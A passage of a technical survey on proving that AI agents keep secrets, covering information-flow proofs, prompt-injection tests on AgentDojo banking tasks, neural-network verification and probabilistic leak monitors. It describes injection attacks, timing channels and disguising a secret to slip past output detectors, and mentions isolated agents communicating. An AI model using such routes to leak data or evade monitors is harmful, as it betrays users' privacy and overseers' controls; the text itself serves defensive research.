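The left side is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If runs fail to finish 4% of the time with one secret and 6% with another, the outputs differ by at most 5% on this measure. The probability of a single output can change by more than this bound, but never by more than the larger failure rate. In the slot example, both sides equal ¼, while the probability of slot 10 falls from ½ to 0.

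The bound is practical because a developer can estimate failure rates by testing, but it needs a rate for each secret that matters. It also counts only the results of finished runs, so it misses what a contact learns from never getting a reply, or from the several emails a real assistant may have sent before it stops. Each further run can leak a little more, so an agent that keeps retrying could leak far more than the bound for one run suggests.

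### Proving it by skipping the secret parts

The proof has to produce a suitable ω for every program. Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, for a fixed observer. It follows the ordinary rules until a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, then skips that computation and returns an empty placeholder. The proof combines three facts about this skipping version:

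1. It gives every visible result at least as much probability as the ordinary version does. A skipped computation can't loop forever or fail a check, and it couldn't have changed anything visible anyway, because the ordinary rules stop it from writing to a public conversation.
2. It gives the same probabilities for any two starting points that look the same to the observer, because it never uses the values in which they differ.
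3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

Let ω be the skipping version's distribution. The first fact gives μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω, the second ensures that the same ω works for both starting points, and the third makes ω a valid choice. In the slot example, the skipping version tosses the coin, ignores the branch that depends on the interview and offers each slot half the time, which is the ω used above.

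Smith and Alpízar obtained ω by removing the secret parts of the program's text before the run. That doesn't work for an agent whose model writes code during the run, because neither the code nor its labels exist beforehand. The skipping version needs 76 rules, and the Lean file that proves the first fact has more than 12,000 lines.

The theorem covers a model that an attacker fully controls, because any code the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

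### Why endorsement can't release a secret

Agents sometimes need to act on untrusted data. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent asks a quarantined model to sort an incoming email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject of its answer. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program has to endorse the category first. LLMbda has an explicit `endorse` operation, so a reviewer can find every place where a program endorses data.

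Endorsing a value replaces its trust mark but keeps its secrecy mark. A secret password, for instance, becomes trusted but stays secret. The endorsed value also inherits the label of the code that performs the endorsement.

To show that endorsement preserves secrecy, Garby and colleagues consider an observer who sees all public data, trusted or untrusted. Endorsing a value doesn't change whether this observer can see it, so the skipping proof still works. Secrecy therefore holds regardless of what untrusted text an attacker supplies or how often the program endorses it.

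Integrity has no such protection, because the purpose of endorsement is to weaken it. However, if an attacker's text becomes code, that code automatically runs under an untrusted label, and anything it endorses stays untrusted. This safeguard fails if the program has already endorsed the text, so Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that marks endorsed values and refuses to endorse them again.

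A second wrapper endorses only values from a fixed list, so an attacker choosing among n values controls at most log₂ n bits. It has to endorse the value before comparing it with the list, because comparing an untrusted value would make the branch untrusted and the endorsement useless. If the value isn't on the list, the wrapper returns the original, untrusted copy. Garby and colleagues have not proved what either wrapper guarantees.

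The calendar assistant needs the opposite operation, declassification, because "Thursday is taken" derives from a secret entry. Garby and colleagues note that the same theorem covers declassification if secrecy and trust are swapped, but it would then protect integrity, not secrecy. Alternatively, the calendar tool could label the busy-or-free bit as public when it reads the entry. The secrecy theorem would then apply to the rest of the entry, but the proof would not guarantee that the tool had labelled the right bit.

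### The banking test

To test whether an agent can be useful under such strict tracking, Garby and colleagues wrote one in LLMbda, called Randori, and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The model writes a plan as code, which often fails at first. Retrying it on real data would put untrusted error messages into the conversation and make the next plan untrusted. Randori therefore tests its plans on made-up data, with tools that make no payments and return placeholder files, then writes a final plan and runs it on the real account.

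The test had 16 tasks, which each agent attempted three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Randori, label checks always on | 36 |
| CaMeL without its policy | 32 |
| CaMeL with its policy | 18 |

The difference between 36 and 32 is well within the margin of error. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 tasks and CaMeL without its policy completed 34. Randori's large lead over CaMeL with its policy is harder to interpret, because Randori's policies are somewhat looser and its plans can endorse data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. These results show that an agent can be useful under a proved runtime, but they don't rule out some loss of usefulness.

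The security test paired each task with nine attacks, giving 144 pairs, and ran every pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan first is usually enough to defeat it, and labels matter mainly for the other 47.

Both successful attacks came from the same pair, in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed what it read, as the task required, so the payment passed the label checks. Without endorsement, the checks block the attack, but they would also block the legitimate payment. Labels record where an instruction came from, and here the user had chosen to trust that source. One of the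 successful attacks on CaMeL used the same kind of task.

Writing the plan first does not always stop an attack. With CaMeL's policy off, two attacks succeeded even though they needed tools that the plan should never have called. The task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the model had written a loop that called whichever tool the file named.

These scores are weak evidence that a proof helps, because systems without one score just as well. According to Garby and colleagues, the Haskell system from *Language-Based Agent Control* resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Another system, tacit, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. Neither system has a machine-checked theorem about the complete agent. AgentDojo also never repeats a run with a different secret, so only the theorem supports LLMbda's secrecy.

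### Machine-checked proofs of other properties

PocketFlow is a small framework that represents an agent as a graph of steps. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies its central loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The paper represents the model as a procedure with no body, so the proof must cover every action the model could return. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a specified folder, call only tools on a list, and take a limited number of steps.

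In the proof, Dafny first checks that an abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. It then checks that each step of a more detailed machine corresponds to a step of the abstract one with the same action and a matching outside effect. A rejected action counts as a step with no effect. Any unsafe step in the detailed machine would therefore imply an unsafe step in the abstract machine, which the first check rules out.

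Moon and Varshney list theft of private data among the failures their approach targets. But their policy checks one step at a time, so it can only limit which files and tools the agent uses. Like Metere's check on skills, it doesn't stop an assistant that is allowed to use both the calendar and email from sending the interview to the contact. The method could handle a stricter policy, such as the calendar machine's ban on sending after reading, because its policies can refer to the current state. One would still have to show separately that this policy implies noninterference.

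*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) secures an agent's long-term memory by treating everything that comes from tools, web pages or files as untrusted. The agent sees such data only as handles, references that hide the contents, until a person or a language model confirms the exact value at a checkpoint. Lean has checked two theorems about a single user's memory.

The first property is that, in any run, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that someone confirmed for that exact tool. The second property compares two runs with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted memory. If the checkpoint displayed the same things and received the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaved the same way in both. This is noninterference except for what the checkpoint reveals. The proof depends on details such as numbering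 trusted and untrusted items separately, because with a shared count, the numbers on visible items would reveal how many items were hidden.

The theorems are about integrity and only partly protect private data. If the agent uses a tool to fetch the interview from the calendar, the entry starts out hidden and can't influence a reply. Once the owner has confirmed the entry for any purpose, the agent may put it into a web search without asking again. If the owner typed the entry into memory, the first theorem allows the agent to email those exact words to the contact. An optional setting extends the checks to tools such as web search, but Lean has checked only part of it.

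A confirmation also applies to a value and a tool, not to a complete transaction, so an agent could combine an account number and an amount that the owner approved for different payments. In tests on four models, PerMIT let through up to 10% of attacks when the checkpoint accepted everything, and none when a language model made the checkpoint's decisions. Part of its protection therefore depends on those decisions, which the theorems take as given.

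*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library that describes each step of a workflow by what it needs and what it should produce, and checks that earlier steps supply everything a later step needs. The proof assumes that every model call produces what it should whenever it gets what it needs. If a run goes wrong, the library helps find the step that broke this assumption, partly by asking another language model.

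On software-engineering and paper-reading tasks, workflows that passed the check scored 11.94% higher on average than those that failed it. The check seems to catch badly specified workflows, but this has little to do with confidentiality. The library includes what Wang and colleagues call information-flow predicates, which track the information each step uses and produces. They could show that the assistant tries to answer the contact before looking up Thursday, but not that its answer mentions the interview.

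| Project | What the proof covers | What it assumes about the agent's model | Does it protect secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | results look the same whatever the secret, apart from whether the run finishes | each reply depends only on its conversation | yes |
| PocketFlow | every file read, tool call and step stays within fixed limits | nothing | only by limiting files and tools |
| PerMIT | untrusted memory affects the agent only through what the checkpoint shows | nothing | only data from outside sources, until someone confirms it |
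| Lean4Agent | earlier steps supply what each later step needs | every call does its job | no |

### Assumptions outside the proofs

**One assumption is that every action passes through the harness**, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It fails if the agent can reach the network or file system another way, such as through a bug in the Python runtime. It also gives little protection if a permitted tool is a general command line, which can do almost anything. LLMbda's theorem has a related limit because it treats tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real mail server is outside it. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been able to communicate. Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified harness inside an ordinary sandbox, so that a bypass does less damage.

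**The proofs assume that the labels and policies are right.** LLMbda, like Microsoft's framework, treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so its theorem doesn't protect secrets that the developer forgot to label. Each tool that sends data out also needs its own label check. A wrong policy can go unnoticed too. Moon and Varshney used language models to write their specifications and proofs, and normally hid the code from the step that chose the safety property, so that the property wouldn't just restate what the code did. In one experiment, they let that step see the code of an agent that didn't fit their template. The model left a field of the template empty, so the rule about that field was true of every run and checked nothing. The proof still passed Dafny and three extra tests meant to catch weak specifications.

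**These proofs don't rule out timing leaks.** PerMIT's theorems and PocketFlow's proofs exclude timing, and LLMbda's theorem covers results but not how long they take. In the LLMbda program above, the forked conversation already contains the entry, so the model's code could ask for ten more model replies there if the entry is an interview and none otherwise. The contact would receive the same message either way, but several seconds later if the entry is an interview. Sending messages to the contact at fixed times would hide this difference, as long as the agent always finished in time.

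**The proved model matches the running code.** LLMbda has the smallest gap between the two because its interpreter is itself a Lean function and calls the language model directly. A further theorem shows that the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes, if each reply is an independent random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. A model provider that remembered earlier conversations would break this condition, and information from the forked conversation could then reach the main one without a label. The proof also doesn't cover the network code or the Python layer that connected Randori to AgentDojo.

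For PocketFlow, Dafny generates the Python code that runs, so users have to trust Dafny's compiler and a small piece of code that turns the model's text into actions. The gap between the proof and the running code is wider for PerMIT. Lean has checked a model of the memory interface, and Jiang and colleagues list ten differences between that model and their written specification. They also note that the proof doesn't show a deployed harness follows the model.

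One way to narrow the gap is to prove something about the compiled program. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that does this for open-source libraries. The project compiles each library together with an existing test program into a single executable. A Claude agent then writes a proof that the executable does not crash on any input under 64 MB, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the proof. Users still have to trust the formal descriptions of the processor and the operating system, the proof checker, and the statement proved.

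Lim and colleagues show how much depends on that statement. In their example, a library has functions to open a stream, read from it and close it, and the test program reads only once. The proof that this program never crashes is correct. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the stream's end, because the library limits each read to the size of the whole stream instead of the bytes that remain. Such a bug in an agent's tool could expose another user's data unlabeled.

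Lim and colleagues propose proving libraries against test programs that make every permitted sequence of calls, and have published such programs for 29 libraries as open challenges. For an agent with lasting memory, such a sequence would have to span several tasks.

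## Can the learned component itself be verified?

Verification that assumes the model may return anything can raise false alarms, as with the calendar harness's unguarded ACK action. The developer could dismiss such an alarm with a proof about the installed model.

Such a proof has to compare two inputs. Let act(p, s) be the action the model chooses for public input p and secret input s. The choice of action reveals nothing about the secret if

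act(p, s) = act(p, s′), for every p and all secrets s and s′.

This is noninterference for a single decision. A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so the question has a definite answer, but p usually has too many possible values to try one by one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In many networks, each neuron then replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU.

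Suppose a tiny network decides whether the calendar assistant performs ACK, which sends "I'll get back to you". The input p, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the contact's email asks for an answer. The input s is 1 if Thursday's entry is an interview and 0 otherwise. The network computes

u = max(0, p + 0.1s),

v = max(0, p − 0.1s),

score = u + v − 1.

The assistant performs ACK if the score is above 0 and THINK otherwise.

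Interval bounds are the simplest way to cover every p at once. They give the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Here u lies between 0 and 1.1 and v between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1.1. Applying these bounds to two copies of the network separately proves nothing, because the calculation doesn't account for both copies receiving the same p, and so allows one to score −1 and the other 1.1.

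Bounding the difference between the copies keeps that fact. This difference, Δ, is a value when s = 1 minus the same value when s = 0.

1. The total in the first neuron is never negative, so Δu is exactly 0.1.
2. The total in the second neuron falls by 0.1, but ReLU may hide some or all of the fall, so Δv lies between −0.1 and 0.
3. Δscore therefore lies between 0 and 0.1.

An interview raises the score by at most 0.1, so the actions can differ only if the score without an interview is between −0.1 and 0. Verifiers handle such cases by splitting the input range and bounding each part again, a method called branch and bound. If p is below 0.1, both scores are below −0.8, so both copies perform THINK. If p is at least 0.1, the second neuron's total is never negative either, so Δv is exactly −0.1 and Δscore is 0. The two copies therefore choose the same action for every p.

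A small change to the weights breaks this. If the second neuron ignored s, an interview would raise the score by 0.1 for every p. At p = 0.48, the score would be −0.04 without an interview and 0.06 with one, so the contact would get a reply only if there was an interview. The contact writes the email and can try different wordings to reach such a value of p.

The original network also leaks if the assistant picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend on the score, as language models usually pick their words. With the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the probability of ACK at p = 0 is 26.9% without an interview and 28.9% with one. Keeping the secret then requires the score to be the same with and without an interview for every p, which is stricter than requiring the same decision.

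### Allowing exceptions when the network is unsure

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) automates a check of this kind for small networks. The paper is about robustness and fairness, but its fairness property has the same form as the secrecy question. That property requires the network to give the same decision to two people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but are otherwise alike within a tolerance.

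The verification used Marabou, a solver for networks with ReLU neurons. The encoding contains two copies of the network, each with one variable for every neuron's input, one for its output, and equations for the weights. The solver searches for a matching pair of inputs that produce different decisions.

Their definition requires the two decisions to agree only if the network's confidence in at least one of them is above a threshold κ. The network's last layer turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Robustness needs an exception like this because a network that can give two answers must switch between them somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close.

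Marabou can't represent softmax, so Athavale and colleagues approximated it with maximum functions and 35 straight line segments. For n possible decisions, the error is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the error of the line segments, 0.005 in their experiments. The bound is 0.01 for two decisions and 0.51 for ten. With ten decisions, proving the property for real confidence above 0.99 would mean proving it for approximate confidence above 0.48. This makes the method much less suitable for an agent that chooses among ten tools.

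The experiments used networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on public datasets including German Credit, which covers loan applicants, and data from COMPAS, a system that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit, age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
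| COMPAS, gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The German Credit network has only two possible decisions, so its confidence is always at least 50%. The proofs therefore cover nearly every applicant and come close to showing that gender and age don't influence the decision. The COMPAS proof took almost three hours and applies only when the network is more than 99.9% confident.

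A confidence threshold works poorly for secrecy. The leaky version of the tiny network satisfies the property at a threshold of 0.53, because its confidence is lower than that wherever its two copies disagree. The contact can still learn the secret with an email at p = 0.48. If the harness sends ACK only when its probability is above 0.53, the leak moves to an email at p = 0.54, where that probability is 52.0% without an interview and 54.5% with one. Secrecy also has less need than robustness of an exception for low-confidence outputs, because the public input is identical in both copies, and the original tiny network satisfies the exact property without one.

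### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Network verifiers have improved a great deal, mostly on questions about one network and one small region of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which tools must prove or refute given properties within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses branch and bound, with bounds that track how each neuron depends on the inputs instead of only its lowest and highest values. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

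The largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Language models are transformers, a more complicated kind of network. The contest's transformer benchmark contains two image classifiers, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Its proposers deliberately kept them small and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and 13 million times the size of these transformers.

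Size is only part of the gap. A typical contest problem is to determine whether tiny changes to one image can alter its classification. Secrecy has to hold for every email, and a different secret can change whole sentences of the input. A language model also writes one token at a time and reads each token back before choosing the next, so a proof about a reply has to cover many rounds of computation. Ladner and colleagues cite early work on GPT-style models, *ZonoGPT* (2026), but the contest included no network that generates text.

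The benchmark closest to language is safeNLP, which concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human or avoid harmful medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the language model or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box. Still, a harness could use a classifier of this size for a narrow decision, such as whether an email deserves an acknowledgement, and a two-copy check of that classifier would be realistic.

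Such checks are now easier to express because VNN-LIB 2.0, the contest's new format for properties, lets one property refer to several copies of a network. Some benchmarks already compare two inputs. For example, one requires a network used in databases or video streaming to give a larger output for a larger input. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests whether a network leaks secret information.

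A verifier's answer is also weaker evidence than a proof that Lean or Rocq has checked. The contest recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The proof for the tiny network relies on +0.1 and −0.1 cancelling exactly, and rounding could prevent this for an email right at the switching point. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

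### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One approach, certified training, calculates interval bounds during training and penalises the network when the bounds allow a wrong answer. The contest included six image classifiers trained this way. The table gives results for two of them, where an attacker may change each colour value by up to 2/255. A certified answer is one that a verifier has proved correct for every such change.

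| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network is more accurate but has fewer certified answers, at least partly because the verifier more often failed to finish within 1,000 seconds. When the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, the standard network's accuracy falls to 57.19% and the share of its answers that are certified falls to 35.49%.

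These guarantees concern robustness, but a developer could train for secrecy in a similar way, by penalising the largest difference that a secret can make to the scores. In the tiny network, that difference is 0.1. Such training would make sense for a network that also produces something for the owner, such as a private note. If the network produces output only for the contact, withholding the secret from it is simpler and needs no proof.

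### Controllers that act again and again

Verifying one decision isn't enough if each action changes what the network receives next. For systems with continuous state variables, such as position or temperature, engineers often use barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most 0 in every starting state, above 0 in every bad state, and never increases in a step. B ≤ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant that rules out every bad state.

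A barrier certificate can also relate two copies of a system. Suppose a room's temperature x becomes 0.9x + u at each step, where u is the heating. An outsider can't distinguish temperatures that are at most 1 degree apart. Two copies with temperatures x and x′ start at most 1 degree apart and receive the same heating. The function

B(x, x′) = (x − x′)² − 1

is at most 0 at the start and above 0 exactly when the outsider could tell the copies apart. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, so B never increases and the outsider can never distinguish them.

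Researchers have mainly used this method to prove opacity. A system is opaque if, for every run that starts in a secret state, some run from a non-secret state looks the same to the outsider. The outsider can then never be certain that the system started in a secret state. Opacity is weaker than noninterference because the matching run may be very unlikely, which would leave the outsider almost certain that the starting state was secret. Opacity also allows the outsider to learn that the starting state was not secret.

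Liu and Zamani (2021), in *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates*, proved opacity for a vehicle on a road 10 units long. The secret is whether it started in the first unit, and the outsider sees its position to within 1 unit. Their certificate is a polynomial in the positions and speeds of two vehicles. It works because, for any vehicle that starts in the secret stretch, another vehicle can start at most 1 unit ahead, outside that stretch, and copy every change of speed.

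They also define a certificate that a system is not opaque, and apply it to a house with two rooms. The secret is whether the first room started above 21.5 °C, and the outsider sees the second room's temperature to within 1 degree. They report that the house is not opaque, but under their own equations it appears to be. Suppose the first room starts at 22 °C in one run, which is secret, and at 21.4 °C in another, which is not, while the second room's starting temperature and all the heating are the same. The larger of the two rooms' temperature differences between the runs starts at 0.6 degrees and shrinks at every step, so the second room's temperatures never differ by as much as 1 degree. Every secret start has a similar non-secret match, so the house is opaque. Numerical solvers find these certificates, and this example is a good reason to check them independently.

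*Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to properties written in HyperLTL. In its example, the secret is again where a vehicle started, but the outsider sees only the vehicle's speed, to within 0.15. Finding the certificate took about 35 seconds. The speed doesn't depend on the starting position, so this system is almost obviously opaque. The paper also proves a safety result, that a room's temperature stays between 20 and 25 °C despite small differences in its starting value. It writes a form of noninterference as a formula but doesn't prove it for any system.

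Their method for finding certificates requires the system's equations to be polynomials, which ReLU networks are not. For non-polynomial systems, they suggest using other solvers or training a neural network to serve as the certificate.

*Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the second idea to systems with random disturbances. Its certificates give a lower bound on the probability that a property holds. The framework covers opacity and its near opposite, detectability, which requires that the outsider can work out the system's state.

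Their worked example is about detectability. The state x becomes 0.9x plus noise at each step, and the outsider sees x² to within 0.5. The property being tested is whether the outsider can locate x to within 0.8 after ten steps, which is rarely possible because x and −x give the same reading. The probability of success was about 8.1% in simulation, and the certificate gave a lower bound of 4.09%. Cui and colleagues checked the certificate at 50 points along each dimension and found no violations, but there could still be violations between those points, so the bound is not proved. For opacity, they give the theory but no example.

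None of these three works verifies a neural controller. In the 2026 example, the neural network is the certificate, and the system it describes has no controller. The results for neural controllers concern safety and stability. For instance, the 2026 competition included a benchmark on the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor.

### Replacing the network with a short program

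Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found the network verifiers of the time ineffective for neural controllers that run indefinitely in complex surroundings. They therefore looked for a short program that imitates the network and is simple enough to prove safe. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the program has the form

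action = θ₁ × angle + θ₂ × angular speed.

The method has three steps:

1. A search adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ so that the program acts like the network in simulated runs, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
2. A solver looks for a barrier certificate for the program and the pendulum's equations together.
3. If some starting states remain uncovered, the method builds another program for them and joins the programs with "if" conditions.

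The first program for the pendulum was −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular speed. A stricter limit of 23 degrees on the pendulum's lean required a program with three branches.

The network usually performs better than the program, so it stays in control, but a shield predicts the next state before each action. If that state lies inside the region covered by the certificates, the shield allows the network's action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the system inside the region. The guarantee holds only if the equations describe the real system well enough.

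In 1,000 simulated runs of the pendulum, the network alone failed 60 times. With the shield it never failed, and the shield intervened only 65 times. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control problems with 2 to 18 variables. Eight of the networks failed at least once without a shield. The shields prevented every failure and increased running time by 2% to 21%. In all 15 problems, the shielded network also reached a steady state sooner than the program alone.

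All of these proofs are about safety. A shield leaves the network free to choose among safe actions, so it doesn't protect secrets. If ACK and THINK both count as safe, the network can still signal an interview by choosing between them.

The program alone can protect a secret if it replaces the network completely. For the tiny calendar network, the rule "perform ACK if p is above 0.5" makes the same decision as the network on every input. The rule doesn't use s, so no solver is needed to show that it keeps s secret. No short program could replace a language model that writes whole replies, but one might replace it for a narrow decision like this.

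## What can be promised when a leak can only be bounded or estimated?

Network verifiers can't yet handle a language model that writes whole replies, and a harness may rely on components that sometimes fail, such as a detector that searches outgoing text for private data. A developer then can't prove noninterference but may still be able to support a weaker claim. The table gives three such claims about the calendar assistant, with made-up numbers.

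| Claim | Kind of guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "This reply contains private data with probability at most 30%." | a proved upper bound on a probability | the detectors' error rates and the rules for each tool |
| "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of runs leak." | a statistical statement from samples | whether the test runs resemble real ones |
| "The interview contributes at most 0.01 bits to this word." | an estimate of how much information flows | how the model responds to tiny changes in its input |

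### Adding up uncertain risks

Agents that track labels treat each piece of data as either secret or not, but the label often has to come from a classifier, which returns a probability. A simple monitor compares each probability with a threshold and then discards it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows how this goes wrong. An agent is about to send an outside service some text that depends on two earlier messages. The policy forbids sending it if either message contains protected company information. The classifier puts the risk at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 allows both.

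The policy concerns the chance that at least one message is sensitive, which is

- 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875, if the two risks are independent;
- at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 in general, with the maximum when the messages are never both sensitive.

Both numbers exceed 0.5, so a monitor that applied the threshold to the whole action would block it. The block might be unnecessary, because the risk is 0.45 if the second message is sensitive only when the first is.

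Assuming independence is more dangerous when a leak requires several safeguards to fail together. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of private entries. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same entry 1% of the time. But if they fail on the same abbreviations, both may miss up to 10% of entries, and you can't rule this out from the individual rates alone. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that runs one redaction tool twice on the same file, where the second run misses whatever the first one missed.

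### Computing the worst case

Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a monitor that calculates the highest risk consistent with the known probabilities. They write the policy in Datalog, a language of rules for deriving facts from other facts. Each tool has a rule for when its output is sensitive. A copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file is sensitive if either part is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original is and the redaction fails.

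In their main example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends it to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails 10% of the time. An exact calculation uses a linear program, which maximises a sum subject to constraints that are also sums. It has one variable for each combination of true and false facts, holding that combination's probability. The constraints are:

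- The probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative.
- Combinations that break a rule have probability 0.
- Each starting fact has its known probability, or one within a known range.

The solver then finds the largest possible probability that the outgoing file is sensitive. Here it is 30%, which occurs if the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive and never when file B is. Assuming independence gives 27.2%, so a monitor that made this assumption and blocked actions at a risk of 30% or more would wrongly let this one through.

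The number of variables in the linear program doubles with each added fact, so 30 facts need more than a billion. The researchers therefore replace it with a semidefinite program, which keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 30 facts that is 496 numbers. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because a rule with more inputs can be split into steps with two inputs each. The solver searches all tables of these numbers that fit the rules and give no weighted sum of the facts a negative average square.

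Every real probability distribution produces a table that meets these conditions, so the maximum over all tables is never below the true worst case. Some tables match no real distribution, so the result can be too high. The program as printed doesn't require the probability of a pair to be at least 0 and no more than that of either fact. Without this requirement, it gives about 50% for the example. Adding it keeps the method sound and gives exactly 30%. The benchmark results are so close to the exact answers that the researchers' software probably includes a similar requirement.

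In the benchmarks, an action counted as risky if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. These are the results for a threshold of 0.2 on tasks from Intercode, a set of command-line problems.

| Method | Risky actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an older solver, with a 15-second limit | 100% | 97.9% |
| random sampling that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% |
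| a separate threshold for each fact | 71.6% | 98.6% |

The semidefinite program took 0.2 seconds on average, and Praline took 1.0. On larger problems about leaks in cryptographic software, Praline took 0.3 seconds and the semidefinite program took 1.9. The researchers generated the risk figures for the agent tasks at random and left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules. The results therefore show that the approximation is accurate on small problems, but they don't show how often real agents leak.

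Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If the two messages in the first example tend to be sensitive together, the chance that at least one is sensitive can't exceed 0.5875. In a version of the Intercode tasks where all the input files were positively correlated, only 60.6% of the independent method's blocks were justified at the same threshold. The semidefinite program could use the correlation, and 98.2% of its blocks were justified.

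The worst-case bound becomes useless on long tasks. If a reply draws on 100 notes that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, whereas the chance would be 63% if the notes were independent. Information about correlations can tighten the bound, but somebody has to justify it. The method also needs a rule for every tool, which is hard to supply for an agent that writes and runs its own scripts.

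### Can an attacker change the error rates?

The calculation assumes that each tool's failure rate is known. To estimate it, a developer runs the tool on examples with known answers, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit that holds with, say, 95% confidence. If the proved bound uses two such limits, the developer can be only 90% confident that both are right, and therefore that the bound holds.

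Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers may know the failure rates but can't change them. They suggest this could be justified if the tool receives input only from trusted sources or resists the manipulations an attacker could try, but they don't test either condition.

This assumption would be hard to meet for the calendar assistant, because outsiders can put text into the calendar. An injected instruction could make the model translate "interview" into another language, or put spaces between its letters, before the detector checks the reply. A detector that misses 10% of ordinary entries might miss all the disguised ones. The worst-case calculation holds however the failures are related, but not if the failure rate rises, so it is better evidence about accidents than about attacks. Its rules also track data only from file to file, so they miss leaks through the choice of action.

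### Testing probabilities by sampling

Statistical model checking runs a system many times to test a claim about probabilities. It treats the system as a black box, so the size of the language model doesn't matter. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) applied it to claims that compare several runs and introduced HyperPCTL\*, a logic for expressing and comparing the probabilities that randomly chosen runs have some property.

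For the scheduling assistant, which offers the contact slot 10 or slot 11, the claim would be

|P(slot 11, given an interview) − P(slot 11, given an ordinary meeting)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference the owner will tolerate. A single-run monitor can't detect this leak without false alarms, but a tester can estimate both probabilities from many runs.

Wang and colleagues instead write such claims as the probability that "if the secret is an interview, the assistant offers slot 11". That statement is true of every run without an interview, so if the two secrets are equally common, the difference between the probabilities is halved. ε then has to be half as large to give the same protection.

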